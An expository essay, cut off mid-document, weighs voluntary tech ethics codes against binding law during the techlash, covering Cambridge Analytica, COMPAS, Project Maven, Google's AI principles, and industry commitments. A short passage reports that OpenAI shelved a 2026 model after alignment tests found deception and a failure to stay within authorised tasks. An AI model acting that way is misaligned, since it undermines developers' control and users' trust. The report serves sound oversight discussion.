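# Law, Ethics Codes and the Techlash: Whether Law Can Constrain Technology Firms, and How Law Itself Reflects Inequality

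## The techlash and the choice between ethics codes and law

The techlash is a backlash by the public, politicians and workers against large technology companies, chiefly American ones such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, that grew from about 2016. Companies first responded with tech ethics, which consisted of voluntary principles, advisory boards, training and internal rules by which they promised to govern their own products. Many critics found these too weak and asked for binding law, which public authorities make and courts or regulators can enforce. Some legal scholars then objected that law had contributed to the problem from the start, because it had helped determine who profited from digital technology and who was harmed by it. The debate, which has taken place mostly in the United States and the European Union, is therefore about both whether law can constrain technology firms and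 how far law itself reflects the inequality that many critics want it to remedy.

### The events behind the backlash

By 2018 the word "techlash" was common enough for Oxford Dictionaries and the *Financial Times* to name it among their words of the year. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, traces the backlash to a run of controversies that began in 2016, when elites were optimistic about technology.

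During the 2016 US presidential election, fraudulent news stories spread widely on social media, and many commentators, including Hillary Clinton, blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory. Some of the material came from Russia. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), found that the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-backed organisation, had used American platforms to harm Clinton's chances and inflame disputes over race, immigration and gun rights. The agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. It also posted more after election day, by 59 percent on Facebook and 238 percent on Instagram, though these figures do not show how many votes its posts changed. Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, nonetheless concluded that Congress could not expect the companies to take adequate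 precautions on their own.

In 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their permission to target advertisements for Trump's 2016 campaign. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later brought a case against the firm, and Phillips describes the scheme in *Opinion of the Commission*. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran an app that offered Facebook users a few dollars to answer a survey and hand over their profile data. Half of the participants refused at first. The operators then promised that the app would not download names or other identifying information, but it collected each participant's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile.

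About 250,000 to 270,000 people took part. Through them, the app collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, most of whom had never seen it. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' survey answers and the pages they had "liked". He then used it to estimate the friends' personalities from their likes alone, and matched the scores to voter records. Facebook's developer tool allowed apps to gather friends' data in this way. The company had announced a stricter version in April 2014 but gave existing apps, including Kogan's, another year. Facebook had therefore permitted much of what angered the public, and the FTC's case over the data harvest rested on the false promise to participants.

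Google's own employees objected to its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest in April 2018. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). The signatories wanted Google to cancel the project and to write, publish and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

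The fourth case concerned a much smaller company, Northpointe. Courts in several US states used its COMPAS software to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in 2016, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

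Northpointe disputed the analysis. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) reports that the company maintained that the score predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race. The disagreement was partly about what to measure. ProPublica also found that the software made mistakes at roughly the same rate for Black and white defendants, but the mistakes tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white ones. Defendants could not check the calculations themselves because Northpointe treated them as proprietary. A Wisconsin judge who had seen one man's score rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months after the software's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing.

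### What the public thought

The usual measure of the techlash is a Pew Research Center survey series, reported in *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. In 2015, 71 percent of Americans believed that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019 only 50 percent did, while the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17 to 33 percent. Views worsened to a similar degree in both parties. Gallup and Knight Foundation also reported that favourable views of the internet industry fell from 60 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2019.

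More Americans still saw technology companies as a good influence than as a bad one in 2019, and Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* argued that the hostility of politicians and the press did not necessarily extend to the general public. The decline also did not continue on every measure. When Pew Research Center (2024) asked about the effect of various institutions that January, 53 percent gave technology companies a positive rating.

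Americans' confidence in large technology companies has fallen. According to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, 20 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them in June 2026, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded and down from 32 percent when it first asked in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32 to 41 percent in a single year. Americans have little confidence in most institutions, but no other institution in the survey had a similar rise. Concern about technology companies' power seems to have grown too. In 2018, 55 percent of Americans told Pew that technology companies had too much power and influence; in July 2026 the figure was 71 percent in a YouGov survey reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The comparison is rough at best, because the later poll was commissioned by a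 trade association of smaller technology firms, which has an interest in the result.

### Principles and ethics boards

Google's response to the Maven protest shows how the first answer to the techlash developed. In June 2018, within weeks of the resignations, the company published a set of AI principles. Kelleher (2018) reported that it pledged to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Employees got the written policy they had asked for, but it was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology they had proposed.

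Other organisations were doing the same. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of such documents at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of new AI principles "every other day". Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of principle, 16 of which dated from 2018. A broader count in 2019 found 84 sets of guidelines worldwide, none from Africa or South America. The documents shared much of their vocabulary, including fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency.

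Microsoft, Google, Facebook, the AI laboratory DeepMind and Axon, a maker of police equipment, also set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Universities added ethics courses, with more than 300 on one crowdsourced list, and government bodies, including the US Department of Defense and others in Dubai and Mexico, adopted their own principles. The boards generally could not veto projects, and critics including Green suspected ethics washing, the use of ethical language to deflect criticism and delay regulation.

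### What separates a code from a law

A company's code of ethics and a law may contain the same rule, such as a ban on misleading people about their data. They differ in who makes the rule, who can invoke it, and what happens when someone breaks it.

A company writes its own ethics code and can rewrite it. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, Google had removed the language on weapons from its AI principles by 2026, and more than 580 employees were petitioning the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military projects. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that staff now had limited leverage after a new Pentagon contract. Outsiders have even less, since a code normally gives customers and bystanders no right to demand anything. A breach may damage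 the firm's reputation and lead some staff to leave. That can be enough to restrain the firm, as it was in 2018, but it depends on people being angry at the right moment.

Legislatures make laws, and a firm cannot change them on its own. Regulators, and in many cases injured people, can invoke a law whether or not the company agrees, and a breach can bring fines, damages or a court order. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, the FTC imposed a $5 billion civil penalty on Facebook for violating an earlier order about users' control over their privacy. It also required Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. But the FTC did not issue its complaint against Cambridge Analytica itself until more than a year after the firm had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018.

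Binding law comes in several forms. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices and which Phillips applied to Cambridge Analytica. A regulation, in American usage, is a more detailed rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. Under the FTC's procedural rules, for example, a company that ignores a complaint loses the right to contest it, which is how the Cambridge Analytica case ended. The European Union uses the word differently. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on personal data, is itself legislation and binds firms directly in every member state.

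A person or company that claims a legal injury can bring a private lawsuit without waiting for a regulator. For example, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sued Uber for allegedly stealing its technology. But only those whose injury the law recognises can bring such suits.

Soft law falls between company codes and statutes. It consists of guidelines, standards and commitments, often from official bodies, that shape conduct although no court enforces them directly. The AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are soft law. Governments have endorsed them, but companies face no penalty for disregarding them.

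Ethics codes and law overlap, because a statute against deception can give a voluntary promise legal force. Cambridge Analytica had voluntarily joined Privacy Shield, a framework under which American companies certified that they would protect personal data from Europe. Its website continued to advertise its participation after the certification had lapsed, and the FTC held the firm liable for the false statement. This approach works best for specific claims that a regulator can check against records, such as whether a certification is current. A regulator would have difficulty proving that a firm had broken a principle as vague as "AI should be socially beneficial."

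### From free speech to inequality

Campaigners had fought over the internet, often over law, for decades before the techlash. Salomé Viljoen (2021), a legal scholar writing in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, explains why those campaigns had little to do with inequality. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union came from a civil libertarian tradition that sought to protect individual users and creators, mainly from government overreach. They opposed the mass surveillance by US agencies that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They also campaigned over two laws because of their effect on free speech: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which governs copyright online, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post.

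On this view, a company that collected data to sell advertising was a concern mainly when the state might obtain the data or when speech might suffer. The view left out how much money the company made from the data and what bargaining power it gained over workers, tenants or smaller businesses.

During the techlash, Amazon warehouse workers and Uber and Lyft drivers protested over their conditions alongside Google's engineers. Critics rejected the industry's usual justification for its wealth, that technological progress on its terms would eventually benefit everyone. Viljoen therefore reads the techlash as an egalitarian movement against the distribution of wealth and power in the digital economy. Polls partly support this reading. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2019 voters saw big government as a greater threat to the country's future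 than big technology companies, by 58 to 35 percent. In June 2026 they ranked the companies as the greater threat, by 52 to 47. But people can fear corporate power without wanting equality. In 2018, 72 percent of Americans told Pew that social media sites probably censored political views the companies disliked, which is the old worry about free speech applied to companies instead of the state.

A law that forbids deception or censorship may satisfy someone who mainly fears those harms. But a company can obey many laws without changing how the digital economy distributes its gains, so someone who objects to that distribution has to ask how a law would affect it. This is why Viljoen, in *Ferment is Abroad*, is suspicious of what she calls the lawfulness response, in which firms respond to public anger by promising to obey the law or by supporting new law.

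### The positions and what divides them

Defenders of voluntary ethics believe that codes, boards and trained staff can be useful inside companies, including where no law yet applies. Advocates of binding law answer that companies will break promises that carry no penalty once keeping them becomes expensive. Many technology executives now say they welcome regulation, and their critics ask which regulation they have in mind. Scholars of law and political economy, a school that studies how law creates and distributes economic power, argue that existing law helped produce the harms. Some reformers conclude that the law must be remade, if necessary with bans on particular technologies or business models. Opponents of regulation contend that it does more harm than good.

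These positions differ on whether law changes what firms do, who decides what a legal standard means once it is in force, and whether law reduces or reproduces inequality.

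## The case for voluntary ethics, and its record

Defenders of voluntary ethics point first to speed. Google published its AI principles within weeks of the Project Maven resignations, much faster than a legislature could have passed a statute on military AI. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary measures also let firms try different ways of meeting a goal and use one approach across countries with different laws.

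Voluntary standards can also require more than the law does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), called this soft ethics and distinguished it from hard ethics, the moral reasoning that goes into making or changing laws. Soft ethics concerns what a firm should do once it complies with the law. For example, a company might decide that it should not sell facial recognition software to a police force, even though the law allows it. Floridi assumed that the existing law was reasonably good, so firms cannot use his argument to excuse evading it.

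Legislators need ethics too, because they have to decide what a law is for. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, gives the example of surveillance by companies that collect personal data. Those who object that it discourages individuals from developing freely might accept data collection that helps people find work. Those who worry mainly about harm would want rules against discriminatory effects. Those who believe covert monitoring denies people equal respect may want to ban it. A legislature has to weigh these reasons before it can draft a law, and judges make further moral choices when they interpret it.

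Bietti therefore criticises "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics as a poor substitute for law or justice. Her targets include Paul Nemitz, who asked which problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules. She thinks this question separates law too sharply from the moral commitments behind it. But she does not defend what companies do in the name of ethics, and argues that serious moral reasoning itself shows that they need effective laws and outside checks.

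Bietti's main reason is that employers limit what their ethicists can ask. An in-house ethicist may recommend correcting a facial recognition system that misidentifies Black people, but can hardly demand that the police stop using such systems. Apple barred Joshua Cohen, a philosopher it had hired, from making public appearances. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which Bietti attributes to political pressure after George Floyd's death and not to the company's ethics process. She also warns that a visible ethics programme can persuade the public that a contested practice has become acceptable.

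### The example of medicine

In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) describe ethics as the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. Law can restrain powerful organisations that would otherwise narrow people's choices, and ethical debate lets people question whether the law is right. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and law have developed together.

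Under a test from a 1957 negligence case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice the doctor followed. Critics complained that this let doctors set their own legal standard, and courts no longer defer to medical opinion on what patients should be told about risks. The profession's own rules changed in 1995, when the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, began to set out what good practice requires. Until then it had mainly listed the misconduct that could put a doctor's registration in doubt. Parliament also gave people from outside the profession a place on the tribunals that review the prolonged detention of psychiatric patients.

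Computing has professional codes of ethics but few ways to enforce them. Delacroix and Wagner found that neither of the two main professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), had specified meaningful consequences for members who broke their codes. The ACM says violations are inconsistent with membership but does not make clear whether it would expel violators.

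In 2019 Quebec's government proposed extending engineer licensing to people who develop computer systems. A coalition that included Microsoft lobbied against the bill and suggested certifying only "critical software". Delacroix and Wagner also thought the bill too broad, because it could have covered almost any computer system. They would have started with high-risk uses such as data-driven political campaigning. They also maintain that professional bodies need strong law alongside them. The medical example therefore supports combining ethics with law, but gives little support to codes that companies write and enforce alone.

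### Ethics washing and Wagner's six criteria

Ben Wagner, who co-wrote that proposal, had earlier helped to popularise the charge of ethics washing. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018), he argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. At one conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. Yet she blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, a scandal in which DeepMind was involved.

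Wagner made a similar complaint about the European Commission, which planned to base ethical guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He feared that this would turn rights into unenforceable aspirations, and asked why the Commission did not simply apply the Charter to technology. He also warned of "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose among the many available frameworks.

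Wagner did not reject voluntary commitments altogether. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ones from empty ones. The table applies these criteria to Google's AI principles, published in June 2018.

| Wagner's criterion | Google's principles of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Early and regular involvement of all relevant stakeholders | Google promised to "work with a range of stakeholders" but named none and set no procedure. |
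| A mechanism for independent outside oversight | Google provided none. |
| Transparent procedures for explaining decisions | Google listed four factors for judging likely uses, such as scale and primary purpose, but did not undertake to publish its decisions. |
| A stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing them | Google listed seven objectives and four kinds of technology it would not pursue. It gave little reason for choosing these and said it would adapt its approach over time. |
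| No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights | Google ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of human rights, but kept the judgement for itself. |
| A clear statement of how the code relates to law, especially where they conflict | Google mentioned respect for local legal norms but did not say what it would do if a law required something the code ruled out. |

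Google came closest on human rights and fell well short on oversight. The wording gave the company considerable discretion. It ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but Google could proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. The ban on weapons covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It is debatable whether this would have excluded the analysis of drone footage in Project Maven. Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

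Google's weapons pledge was more specific than most statements of principle, and it cost the company business. Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, acknowledged in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would forgo certain government contracts. According to Green, Project Maven had offered Google a route to billions of dollars in later defence work. If Google had wanted only favourable publicity, it could have published the seven objectives and left out the exclusions.

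### The nine-day council

Google tried to fill the gap in outside oversight the following year. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) announced on 26 March that eight outsiders would advise the company on difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness. They included Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary, but Walker described the council's role as informing the company's work and gave it no power to stop a project.

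Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, James. The staff objected to her views on transgender people. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Much of the criticism was about who sat on the council. Bietti considers this the lesser problem, because even a perfectly balanced board could not have constrained decisions that Google made for profit. The employees who signed the petition also had no formal say, but they influenced the company more in those nine days than its official advisers did.

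### Industry money and the study of ethics

Technology companies also paid for much of the ethics research they could cite. Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame describes the field as part of a lobbying effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. The lab and a Harvard centre were the main hosts of a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance. Most of the money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI.

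Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the group in 2016, and academic and civil society organisations later joined. In 2018 California was expanding its use of algorithms that assess whether to detain people before trial. Research by Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not use such tools. The Partnership instead drafted a statement to the state's judicial authorities that set minimum requirements for using them responsibly. After objections, the Partnership added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the group would "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member.

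Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, find that technology firms use strategies similar to the tobacco industry's when they fund universities. They argue that such funding can improve a company's image, influence which questions scientists study and help the company find sympathetic academics. The human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because, Green reports, it saw no sign that the group had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

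None of this proves that companies dictated results. Ochigame's group worked at a centre the fund supported and still opposed the algorithms outright. Ochigame also accepts that some of the research was useful and that individual researchers could be sincere. The Californian case suggests that industry had more influence over which findings reached legislators than over what researchers found.

### Do codes change decisions?

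The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

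Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. For each, they could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. In one, modelled on the Waymo dispute, they could download company data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Of the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

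The study could have missed a modest effect. On one question about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it. Even this gap was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing so many questions. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that general message. No participant faced a manager, a deadline or a penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence about a code that an employer enforces. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code.

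Knowledge of a real scandal may matter more. One dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to emit less pollution when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to write such software, a significant difference from the students who did not mention it. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Those who remembered Dieselgate also knew of a case in which breaking the rules cost a company billions of dollars.

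### Do companies keep their commitments?

The commitments to the White House make it possible to test companies instead of individuals. By July 2024, 16 firms had signed. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every firm. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

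The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment and none received full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the researchers' standard for arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

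These scores measure disclosure, and a firm may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. Companies have good reason to be discreet, especially about security. Other scores were too generous. Firms averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

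It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House set up no system to monitor the signatories and did not ask them to report what they had changed. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require a public report, for instance after six months.

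### The end of Google's weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles and dropped the list of technologies it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's second inauguration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken a promise it made in response to the Maven protest.

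In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that governments and standards bodies had now published their own frameworks. It also cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies, and companies that shared their values, should work together to support national security. People can reasonably debate these arguments, but the announcement did not mention the pledge they were meant to justify abandoning.

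Google said it would still respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. In 2018 it had applied that test to technologies with a general risk of harm and had ruled out weapons separately. From 2025 it could weigh a weapons project like any other, and an employee who objected could no longer cite a rule against it.

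On the same day that the company removed a restriction that stood in the way of military contracts, it published an updated Frontier Safety Framework, its voluntary internal rules for the most powerful AI models. The update added provisions on security against theft, on preventing misuse and on the risk that a system might deliberately undermine human control.

### Releases and evaluators in 2026

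Voluntary standards can still lead a company to cancel a release. OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included deception and a failure to stay within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

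This is better evidence than a statement of principles, because the company gave up a planned product. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. Outsiders could not tell from the decision alone how the company would treat a less serious failure, or one that might cause a longer delay.

Two companies have since let outsiders see more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations may publish independently within an agreed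 scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements come closer than Google's council to the independent oversight that Wagner asked for. An evaluator who can publish an unwelcome finding can damage a company's reputation, and may give regulators or customers a reason to act. But the companies still decide which evaluators to admit and what to show them, and an evaluator's report does not oblige a company to withhold a model.

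### What would make a code binding

Delacroix and Wagner borrow a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company's ethics code could in principle meet this definition without a new statute, if the company gave an outside body the necessary powers.

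Few of the codes and commitments described here come close. Google's council could have asked questions, but the company had no duty to act on the answers. The White House commitments had no forum until academics began to score them, and a low score brought no penalty. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger because METR can examine the company's conduct and publish its judgement, but any consequences depend on how other people respond. British medicine has all the elements because a professional body can question a doctor's registration and courts can hear claims of negligence.

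Google's ban on weapons was precise enough for outsiders to recognise at least some breaches, unlike its promise to be socially beneficial. But even a clear rule gives little protection if the company can delete it when it becomes expensive, as Google did. To bind itself, a firm would have to give up some control over changes to its ethics code, for example by requiring an outside body to approve them. Companies have rarely done this voluntarily, which is one reason some governments have begun to make safety frameworks compulsory.

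## The case for replacing ethics codes with binding law

Google could drop its weapons pledge in 2025 because nobody outside the company had authority over the pledge. Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, had argued in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) that legislatures should decide questions of this importance. His main evidence that legislators can govern technology was the GDPR. He had helped lead the Commission's work on that law, so he was partly defending his own record.

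### Four sources of power

Nemitz begins by tracing the power of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft to four sources. The companies have money, which buys influence over politics and markets. They control much of the infrastructure of public debate, including the services people use to follow elections. They collect enough personal data to profile almost anyone. They also lead the development of AI, which makes their other advantages more valuable.

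He thinks these sources of power have to be considered together. An oil company may spend as much on lobbying as a technology company, but it does not run the platform where voters discuss the bill it opposes, or hold profiles of those voters. A voluntary code relies on a company with all of these powers to restrain itself.

The argument applies less well to other firms. Northpointe had none of these advantages, yet judges used its scores when deciding how long to send people to prison. In 2018 OpenAI was small and Anthropic did not yet exist, but both now compete with Google for the lead in AI. That lead was therefore less secure than Nemitz feared, although both companies have relied on investment from firms on his list.

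### The lesson of the internet

In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Nemitz believes that legislators took this attitude too seriously and held back from regulating for fear of stifling innovation, and that companies came to treat disregard for the law as a normal part of disrupting an industry. He sees the Cambridge Analytica scandal as one result and warns against repeating the mistake with AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, a book he has since co-written blames three decades of under-regulation for today's concentrations of wealth and power.

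The internet has always been subject to some law. The EU had legislation on personal data from 1995, and the United States had deliberately protected online services through Section 230. Facebook was already under an FTC privacy order when Kogan's app collected its users' data. These facts support Nemitz's complaint that public authorities did too little, but they also suggest that passing a law is not enough.

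### What a parliament has to decide

Nemitz uses the principle of essentiality to separate questions that need law from those that ethics can handle. Under this principle, which comes mainly from German constitutional law, a parliament must make the basic decisions on essential matters itself rather than leave them to ministers or officials. A matter is essential if it affects fundamental rights or is important to the state. The EU treaties similarly reserve the essential elements of a policy area for legislation.

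Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the principle to a new technology in 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The court held that parliament had to make the fundamental decision for or against nuclear power, and found that it had done so in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act required precautions in line with the state of science and technology, and left officials to work out what that meant as knowledge advanced. The court accepted this open wording because it let protection keep up with the science.

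The argument applies to AI because AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and whom the police stop. These decisions affect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. On this view, a parliament must therefore set the basic rules for these systems. A company's ethics code cannot replace those rules, because voters did not choose its authors and no court can enforce it. Ethics can still deal with less important matters.

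The principle of essentiality does not by itself cover private companies. It originally restrained governments, by stopping officials from limiting people's rights without a parliament's approval, and a company that screens job applicants is not exercising power that a parliament delegated to it. To reach such a company, Nemitz also needs the premise that the state must protect people's rights against other private parties. German courts accept this premise, and the European Court of Human Rights does so in many cases. American constitutional law generally does not impose such a duty, so the argument has less legal force in the United States, where most of the companies are based.

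Essentiality also concerns who decides, not what they decide, so a parliament that debated facial recognition and permitted it everywhere would satisfy the principle. To improve the content of decisions, Nemitz proposes impact assessments at three levels. Legislatures would assess a new high-risk technology before deciding how to regulate it. Developers and users of AI would have a legal duty to assess its effects on democracy, the rule of law and human rights. People affected by a system would have a right to an explanation of how it works and how it affects them, even if it does not process their personal data.

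### Is law too slow and too vague?

Critics of regulation object that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and supporters accept part of this. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* points out that democracies work through debate and compromise, which take time, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example.

Nemitz answers that a well-written law does not need to mention particular technologies. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data by any means, so it applied to new products without amendment. Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT temporarily in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot and almost seven years after the EU adopted the law.

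The AI Act is a harder case for him. The Commission proposed it in 2021, with rules that depended mainly on what an AI system was for. Models such as those behind ChatGPT can serve almost any purpose, so legislators had to add a separate chapter for them before the Act became law in 2024. The last of the Act's main rules will not apply until 2028. Broad wording can therefore spare a law some revisions, but it cannot cover every change in how an industry works.

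Engineers also complain that laws are imprecise compared with computer code. Nemitz considers this openness a strength, because courts can apply a general rule to circumstances that legislators did not foresee. The complaint is hard to reconcile with the objection that law falls behind technology, since a statute that named exact techniques and thresholds would be more precise but would go out of date sooner. However, under a general rule, a company may not know what it has to do until a regulator or court tells it.

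### Building codes and seat belts

Nemitz compares AI with older technologies that society has regulated by law. Architects have to follow building codes, and legislators made car manufacturers fit seat belts despite the industry's resistance. He takes these cases to show that public rules can make a technology safer without preventing its development.

The comparison supports him on one important point, that voluntary restraint can put a firm at a disadvantage. A builder who spent more on fire safety could lose business to a cheaper competitor, whereas a building code makes every builder bear the cost. Similarly, a company that follows its ethics code and refuses a profitable contract may lose it to a less scrupulous rival. After Google refused work on Project Maven, the Pentagon found other contractors.

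Seat belts also show that a necessary rule for manufacturers may not be enough if users do not change their behaviour. US federal standards have required belts in new cars since 1968, but most Americans did not wear them until states began to make it compulsory, starting with New York in 1984. Similarly, letting a human overrule an AI system is not enough if the person in charge always accepts its recommendations.

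Both comparisons are weaker where people disagree about the harm. Engineers can measure how much load a beam will carry and test whether a seat belt works in a crash, but ProPublica and Northpointe could not agree on what makes a risk score fair. And a building inspector checks one structure in one place, whereas a company can sell the same AI model for thousands of uses and alter it after the sale.

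The rules also differ in what they cost the companies. Seat belts added to the price of a car but left the business of selling cars intact. A strict limit on collecting personal data would threaten an advertising company's main source of income, so the car industry's defeat does not show that legislators would win a fight over data.

### Human rights instead of ethics

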